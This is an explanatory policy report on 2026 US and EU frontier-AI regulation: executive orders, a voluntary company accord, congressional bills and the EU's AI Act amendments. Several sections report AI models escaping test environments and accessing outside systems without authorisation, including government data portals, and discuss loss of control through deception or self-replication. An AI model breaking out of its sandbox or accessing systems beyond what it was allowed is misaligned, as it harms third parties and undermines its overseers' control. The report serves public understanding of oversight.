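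An earlier outline of the order included a request for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. The administration dropped that version about two weeks before the June signing, after companies complained of overregulation. In the company blog post *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*, Duque (2026) mentions a postponed signing ceremony in May and visible disagreement among officials about how far to go.

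The shorter period gave companies less reason to stay out of the voluntary scheme. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* that a 90-day delay was longer than an entire product cycle. The Congressional Research Service warned, however, that the review might be too short to find some risks, that major developers might decline to take part, and that officials might define covered models too narrowly.

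### The agencies in charge

Three departments lead the work on frontier models: the Treasury, the Department of War through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They only have to consult the Commerce Department, which acts through the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI.

An intelligence agency is reasonably suited to judging models' hacking skill, because its staff know how real attacks work and can use classified information. It is less suited to running a broader programme, and the order does not direct the lead agencies to build expertise in chemical or biological risks.

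Trump provided no new money either, so the agencies have to rely on existing funds. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for its clearinghouse for the next financial year. Trump also wanted to recruit more cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a government hiring programme, which had taken on just ten people by late May, according to Defense One.

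### The secret framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms among those present.

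The framework is unclassified, unlike the benchmark and the threshold. It is supposed to contain the rules on confidentiality, the government's use of models and trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House nevertheless decided to show it only to participating companies. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

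Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By mid-October the administration had reached a separate accord with AI companies, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic uncertainties about the June framework, such as which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

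Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense, because developers could train their models on published questions and hackers could learn from them. These reasons do not apply to the criteria for choosing trusted partners, who receive a commercial advantage as well as a defensive tool. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the researcher Mingyan Liu proposed that NIST publish such criteria. Liu also objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She suggested that research centres that already do classified work for the government check the assessments. This would take time and money, but she thought the burden manageable.

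### How companies have used the process

Several companies gave the government early access while officials were still writing the framework. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, after the government asked it not to begin with a general release. The government approved a broad release on 8 July, and OpenAI went ahead with it the next day. On 21 July Google said it had let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

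Less public information is available for the period after August. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. The White House's September request to hold new models back from the British institute also suggests American reviews were taking place. But the government has not published a list of covered models, and outsiders cannot tell how many have gone through all four steps.

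It is also unclear how free the companies were to refuse testing. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls legally restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the result a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice, the models went off the market altogether, and the government let them return after working with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security.

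Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework was voluntary "in name only". OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks before it agreed to limit its own release. Conner accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but warned that a president could use secret approvals to reward allies and punish critics. The Defense Department had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February. Mowshowitz also considered the scheme a licensing requirement in practice.

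Conner called the export controls a stark contradiction of the clause on licensing, but legally they did not contradict it, because the clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3 and the Commerce Department used a different power. A company deciding whether to submit a model would still have to consider both the order and the export controls. The June order made submission voluntary, but ten days later the government showed that it could take a model off the market anyway.

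### Safety or cybersecurity

Journalists and researchers disagreed about whether the administration had returned to safety policy. In May, when CAISI announced new testing agreements, Axios wrote that the White House was pivoting "toward safety" after pursuing innovation without guardrails. Cameron called the June order a "fundamental shift" from a hands-off approach and thought it would help guard against "potential rogue AI actors".

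The Congressional Research Service instead saw the order as part of a continuing shift from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security, such as protection from cyberattacks. The AI Now Institute article likewise concluded from leaked details that the framework did not seem to address many core concerns about AI safety.

The text of the order supports the cybersecurity reading. It deals with criminals and foreign adversaries who use AI, but not with AI systems that go rogue. The May agreements were closer to safety policy because they also let CAISI test for biological and chemical dangers. Cameron was still right that the administration had changed its mind about oversight. In January 2025 Trump had revoked the instruction to collect developers' test results, and now his officials wanted to examine the models themselves.

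| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as a provisional threshold | Those above a secret threshold on a classified cyber benchmark |
| Misuse | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | Named | Not named |
| Social harms | Discrimination, privacy, disinformation | Not covered |
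| Role of developers | Must report training plans, security and test results | May give the government access for up to 30 days |
| Power to block a release | None | None in the order; export controls used separately |

The 2026 procedure is better in some respects. Government testers with access to a model can find dangers that its developer missed or left out of a report. Trump's benchmark also measures a dangerous skill directly instead of relying on the amount of computation. But Biden's threshold was public, so companies and outsiders could see which models it covered, and his order placed a legal duty on developers. Trump replaced that duty with a voluntary procedure that covered only one of the dangers that had triggered it.

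### Three proposals before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws, although a year earlier Trump had asked for a federal law that would.

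The oldest bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. As introduced, it would require anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* adds that the commerce secretary could suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

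That emergency power is not limited to hacking, so it could cover the pathogen model that falls outside Trump's order. Trahan has since removed the bill's clause overriding stronger state laws. Her new version is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Under the bill, developers would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would verify their safety work. Hashim and colleagues observed that this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It would also give that approach the statutory basis that Conner and other critics had found missing. In September, Schiff (2026) had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*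 about developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", as well as about threats to national security and the economy. Loss of control was therefore among the reasons for the bill.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on loss of control. The Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The draft would respond in several ways:

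- Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally, as well as before release.
- Models would have to meet government safety standards, with civil penalties for violations.
- Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.
- CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

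Testing before internal use matters because the break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July began in the companies' own test environments. A review in the last weeks before public release would do little to prevent such accidents. The liability rule would also address the problem in Trump's criminal provisions, because a victim could seek compensation from the developer even if nobody had told the model to attack.

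Social harms receive much less attention. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer spoke of public safety, infrastructure and national security, but did not mention discrimination or privacy. A separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, but it is not one of the three proposals on frontier AI.

None of the three bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could use the emergency power to halt a model almost immediately.

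## The September 2026 order renaming AI and the accord with companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order did not change which technologies or risks federal policy covers. The same day, he signed an accord in which six American companies promised to control and audit their most advanced models. The accord covers models that act against their developers' wishes, a risk that his June order on testing had left out, but the companies' promises are voluntary.

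### What agencies must rename

The White House argued that American technology had far exceeded what people imagined when they first spoke of artificial intelligence. *Politico* described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the change applies only to new documents. Statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and earlier presidential orders keep the old wording unless someone amends them. Trump's June order therefore still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

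The order also defines "super intelligence" the way federal law already defines artificial intelligence. Both terms mean a machine-based system that works towards objectives set by people and makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" affecting real or virtual environments. Trump's January 2025 order on AI used the same definition (Federal Register, 2025).

The order's term "super intelligence" includes programs that recommend films. AI companies usually use "superintelligence", written as one word, much more narrowly to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities.

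The double meaning of "superintelligence" could cause trouble in legislation. Around the start of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, Giella (2026) reported in the *Newsweek* article *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Such a ban would apply only to systems far more capable than people under the industry's definition, but the order's definition would extend it to systems that recommend films.

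### The deadline for a new definition

Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of super intelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Kratsios was to propose wording for Congress, including possible changes to the definition of AI in current law.

The 60 days ended on 28 November. It is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline, since he could have given the president a draft that the White House did not publish. On 6 December Giella still said that the old statutory definition applied.

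A new definition could have larger effects than the renaming. Wiley Rein expected it to affect the laws behind NIST's work on AI standards and federal research programmes. For example, if Congress limited "super intelligence" to the most capable systems, some of those laws might not cover a simple hiring program.

The firm thought the proposal would probably build on Kratsios's speech to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. He emphasised economic growth and scientific discovery, and argued against new international structures that could constrain innovation. But he also pointed to American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses.

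Trump has asked Congress to write the new term into law. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed on 1 December that from the following year Congress would not use the term for AI in general. He would reserve it for language models that have reached or are close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

### How agencies have complied

Federal officials have mostly followed the order, but not consistently. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, but half of the 12 Office of Science projects listed have "AI" in their names.

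NIST said it was updating its communications, and its testing centre, CAISI, became CAISSI. The White House published the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on a web page whose menu includes the entry "Lead the World in AI".

Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". He has no authority over the terms states use, and Governor Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep using the older term regardless of what the federal government called it.

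Companies now have to work with both "SI" and "AI". Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for a professional association of privacy specialists, described this as a problem for their AI governance programmes. A compliance officer may have to match a federal contract that uses "SI" with state laws and industry standards that use "AI", though the two terms cover the same systems.

### The accord's four layers

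The accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Six executives signed it with Trump: Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the company commitments at Seoul in 2024, did not sign.

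Each company agreed to set up four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
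3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company fixes what they find.

If a model breaks out of a test and enters another firm's network, the company's monitoring should detect the intrusion. If the monitoring fails, the internal team or the outside auditor should discover the fault, and the board committee should make managers fix it.

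The accord covered more risks than the June order, which dealt only with hacking ability. It restored biological and chemical threats, which are also in CAISI's mandate. It also added alignment and unintended access to other systems, which both concern what a model does without permission. The president therefore signed an agreement covering part of loss of control, a risk that administration officials had left out of CAISI's mandate.

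The four layers still do not mention nuclear or radiological weapons, or social harms such as discrimination. They also do not mention models that copy themselves or deceive their operators, although a company that monitored alignment properly would look for both. Anthropic described the danger much more broadly in a leaked prospectus for investors, warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

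### The incidents before the accord

Three of the six companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their first break-ins in July, and Meta reported an incident by early August. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, by the time of the accord, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from an evaluation and then entered someone else's systems without authorisation.

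Some of OpenAI's incidents involved governments. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The American news site Nextgov reported in a September headline that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

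The evidence that these incidents led to the accord's wording is circumstantial. Mascellino links them by timing, noting that the clause on unintended access followed the companies' disclosures. Basu goes further and calls the accord Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Neither quotes an earlier draft or a negotiator explaining the clause.

However, the wording closely matches the companies' disclosures. In June, before those disclosures, Trump ordered officials to measure how well models could hack. In September, he and the companies also addressed models that hack when nobody intended them to.

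The change may have other causes. Webindia123 reports that the White House meeting came after technology executives suggested slowing frontier development to avoid the risk of losing control. Some companies' safety frameworks already covered autonomous models before 2026, so the incidents probably did more to get the subject into a presidential document than to bring it to the companies' attention.

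The incidents also did not change federal testing immediately, since the tests that officials finalised days after the July disclosures still measured hacking ability. The incidents are more clearly linked to the SAFE AI Act, a proposal before Congress, because Representative Sara Jacobs cited models breaking out of test environments when she presented it.

### A "morally binding" promise

The accord created no legal duties, and the signatories set no penalty for breaking it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that falsely told customers it had passed an outside audit might face a deception claim under existing law, but it could openly drop the audits without breaking any legally enforceable rule in the accord.

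The government has no part in the checks. Each company chooses its own outside auditor, and the four layers do not require anyone to publish the results. Companies also choose their financial auditors, but securities law sets those auditors' duties and requires listed companies to publish their accounts. No comparable federal rules exist for audits of frontier models.

The accord is also weaker in one important way than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below a set threshold. The accord's four layers include no such threshold. A company must fix the problems it finds, but it has not promised to stop training while it fixes them.

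Critics objected that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI, and the record of earlier pledges supports their objection. Most of the original Seoul signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promises by the deadline.

Internal controls also may not be enough. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The outside auditor and the board committee are meant to catch such failures, but if the board also ignored a warning, nobody outside the company would have the power under the accord to act on it.

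The administration argues that companies can deal with these problems faster than regulators and with less harm to innovation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" and compared the accord to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang argued that safety and innovation do not conflict, because "Safety is how trust is earned".

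This argument is strongest on speed. The White House got six companies to promise outside audits in a single document, while the bills that would require audits or other independent checks have not passed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve, which is easier than amending a law.

California had already gone further in one respect, because its law can penalise large developers that do not follow their own safety frameworks. For large developers subject to that law, the accord mainly adds the outside auditor and the board committee.

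Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, called the accord only "a start". The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. They set no date for this and said they would carry out the steps whether or not the law required them.

### After the signing

Within a week, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Giella credits Clayton's group with new guidance on corporate compliance, but the announcement she links to came from a separate task force at the Justice Department. Neither body has a role in the accord's four layers.

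Trump sounded more cautious on 4 December. While defending the new name, he said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and added, "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

In Congress, the MONITOR Act and the original version of the FRONTIER Act would make something like the third layer binding.

Until such a law passes, outsiders depend on what the companies choose to disclose. Even when an independent evaluator examines a company's safety work, none of the four layers prevents the company from redacting the published evidence, as the British MP Liam Byrne said Anthropic had done.

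## The European Union's simplification of its AI rules

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a binding law on the most capable AI models. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires their developers to reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control. In July 2026 the EU passed an amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, to make the act easier for businesses to follow. It postponed the rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and medicine but left the duties for the most capable models in place. Six days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties.

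### Two sets of duties

The AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks. It bans a few practices, such as using AI to read employees' emotions. Companies must label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Most other systems face no requirements. An FAQ from the European Commission gives an early estimate that 85 per cent of systems would face none.

The strictest requirements short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of how it is used in one of eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and border control, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must set up a process for managing risks, check the quality of the training data, make sure the system keeps logs, and design it so that people can oversee it.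 These duties address both accidents and social harms. Checking the data, for example, includes looking for biases that could lead to discrimination.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of these models must document how they work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. The Commission can also designate other models, and may consider how autonomously a model works.

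artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the main provision, defines systemic risk as one specific to the most powerful general-purpose models that can spread widely and seriously affect health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of these models must:

- test them, including by trying to make them misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use;
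- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

### The turn to competitiveness

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe had fallen behind in advanced technology, partly because complicated and overlapping rules, including the AI Act, held back its companies. A year later he called on the EU to pause the rules for high-risk AI until it better understood their drawbacks.

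By then the Commission had already given up on the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. Victims often cannot see how a system works, so they struggle to prove that a company's mistake caused the harm. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's breach of its duties had led to the harmful result. The Commission announced the withdrawal on 11 February 2025, the day Vance criticised European regulation in Paris. Its stated reason was that it foresaw no agreement on the text.

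The directive had never become law, so the withdrawal took away no existing right. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must also apply a revised law on defective products, which treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation if faulty AI injures them. But that law does not cover discrimination, so a job applicant wrongly rejected by a biased program would have had more to gain from the withdrawn directive.

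The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. "Omnibus" is the EU's word for a law that amends several others at once. When the Parliament and national governments reached a deal on 7 May 2026, the Commission described the proposal as part of its effort "to boost Europe's competitiveness" in a press release, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The Commission put innovation first in its public case, but it also promised to keep the AI Act's benefits for society, safety and fundamental rights.

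The Parliament approved its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June, and the governments did so on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, just before the main high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August.

### High-risk duties postponed

The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

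The lawmakers gave two reasons for the delay. The technical standards that explain how to meet the requirements were late, and so were the national authorities and testing bodies that would check compliance. Without standards, each company would have had to work out for itself what counted as good enough training data, for example.

The Commission had proposed that the duties begin after a transition period once it confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than the dates that are now law. The Parliament wanted fixed dates. Companies can now plan with more certainty, but the duties cannot start early even if the standards are ready sooner.

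A second provision extends the effect of the delay by exempting high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The original AI Act had a similar exemption, but the Omnibus postponed the cut-off date along with the duties, so hiring programs released during the 16 extra months can also qualify. The lawmakers also made clear that the exemption covers a type of system, not each copy, so a company that sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

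### Duties narrowed

The Omnibus also reduced or simplified several other requirements.

| Subject | Original AI Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must do their best to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support staff in learning, with no required level |
| AI as a safety component of a product | Broad definition | Excludes AI used only for convenience, efficiency and similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health or safety |
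| AI in machinery | AI Act requirements apply directly | Machinery law applies, with matching requirements due by August 2028 |
| AI in other regulated products | AI Act applies alongside product law | The Commission can lift a requirement if product law protects people equally well |
| Systems in sensitive areas that developers judge not to be high-risk | Registration in a public database | Registration with less information |
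| Monitoring a system after sale | Commission to set a binding template for the plan | Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template |
| Simpler paperwork | Small companies | Small and mid-sized companies |

The change to the duty on staff knowledge of AI is the clearest reduction in a duty. The Commission had wanted to go further and make governments, instead of companies, responsible for promoting knowledge of AI. The Parliament restored a duty on companies, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

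How the changes affect regulated products depends on rules the Commission has not yet written. The Commission may lift a requirement only if the overall level of protection stays the same, and it must add requirements to the machinery law matching the AI Act's. If it does both properly, manufacturers will have less duplicate paperwork and people will be as safe as before.

Another provision could help reduce discrimination. To check whether a program treats ethnic groups differently, a company may need data on people's ethnicity, which European law protects strictly. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission, with the same safeguards, to developers and users of other AI systems. But it does not require them to look for bias, and the main duty to do so now starts later.

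The lawmakers also briefly delayed the requirement to mark AI-generated content. Developers whose image, audio, video or text generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add marks that other software can detect.

### New bans on sexual images

The Omnibus added two prohibitions to the AI Act, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems, often called "nudification" apps, that create or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent. The other covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

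A developer breaks the law by selling a system designed for either purpose. A developer can also break the law with a general image generator if users can predictably and repeatedly get such images from it without major technical changes, and the developer has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this. Those steps might include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. People who use a system to make the banned material also break the law, unless they produce it by accident. Testers can still check whether a system would generate child abuse images.

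These prohibitions extend the AI Act's coverage of social harms and carry its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The cost to most developers should be small. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Omnibus, told Tech Policy Press that most developers already had measures in place.

Enforcement is a bigger problem, because it falls partly to national authorities, and only eight of the 27 member states had designated theirs when Tech Policy Press reported on the planned ban. The rules, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), required all member states to publish contact details for these authorities by August 2025.

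### More power for the AI Office

The Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems. These include systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain in charge in some fields, including critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand documents, order companies to give it access, and enter and seal business premises in the EU. It can fine companies that break the rules and charge those that refuse to cooperate up to 5 per cent of their average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company under investigation can offer to change its practices, and the office can make that offer binding.

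These powers make the AI Act easier to enforce against large AI companies, which is unusual for a law presented as relief for business. They do not make the high-risk duties apply any sooner. The AI Office can inspect a chatbot company for banned practices, but until December 2027 it cannot penalise the company for failing to meet the requirements for hiring systems.

### The duties for the most capable models

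The Omnibus did not change the duties for models with systemic risk. In the chapter on general-purpose models, lawmakers amended only Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer give such a code general validity through a formal legal act, which lawmakers thought unnecessary because the codes have limited legal effect. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers developers' duties and publish its conclusion.

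The dates for these models also stayed the same. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Act states these duties only in general terms, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a detailed guide with help from companies, researchers and campaign groups. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report, chaired part of the work. Their guide, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, appeared in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk.

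A company that follows the chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will manage systemic risks. For each model, it then identifies the risks and tests for them, and it may go ahead only if it judges them acceptable under criteria it set in advance. The company normally has to involve independent outside testers. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, but the office does not have to approve the model.

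This resembles what companies promised at Seoul in 2024, including the freedom to set their own thresholds, but a binding law now backs the promises. The Code also gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

Every company that signs the chapter must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
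- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible causes. The EU names the risk more explicitly than either the American accord or CAISI's mandate, and ties it to a legal duty.

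The Code treats discrimination and threats to privacy less strictly. Companies must consider them when they look for further systemic risks, but can conclude that a particular model does not pose them at a systemic scale. In the spring of 2025, seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act complained that a draft had made the assessment of many risks to rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final Code went further by requiring companies to consider these risks, but still left them off the list of four.

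Signing the Code is voluntary. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, invited all developers to join and called the Code "a clear, collaborative route to compliance", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A company that does not sign still has the same legal duties and must find another way to show the Commission that it meets them.

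### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August 2026 the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models, as the British institute still does. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, but that the EU waited months to see Anthropic's Mythos. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic also declined to discuss the model's cyber risks with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

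On 2 August the AI Office gained the power to demand information, test models, and restrict or recall them. It can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulation published on EUR-Lex lets it ask for a model's weights and source code, and for the same access as the developer's own employees. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it named loss of control among the risks that developers must address, alongside weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

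The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some.

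The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July soon became the main test of the new powers. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October Virkkunen said the AI Office had asked for information about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, reported that the office had sent the two companies requests after finding that the documents they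 had volunteered were insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were among those of 24 August.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The models escaped while the companies were testing them, and the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that come from a model's "development". According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission also treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market, for example if the model is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

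*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written before the incidents, sets out four readings of the act that would cover models used only inside a company, along with the arguments against them. The outcome may depend on whether each model was already on sale in Europe when it broke into another company's systems. In September, the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU.

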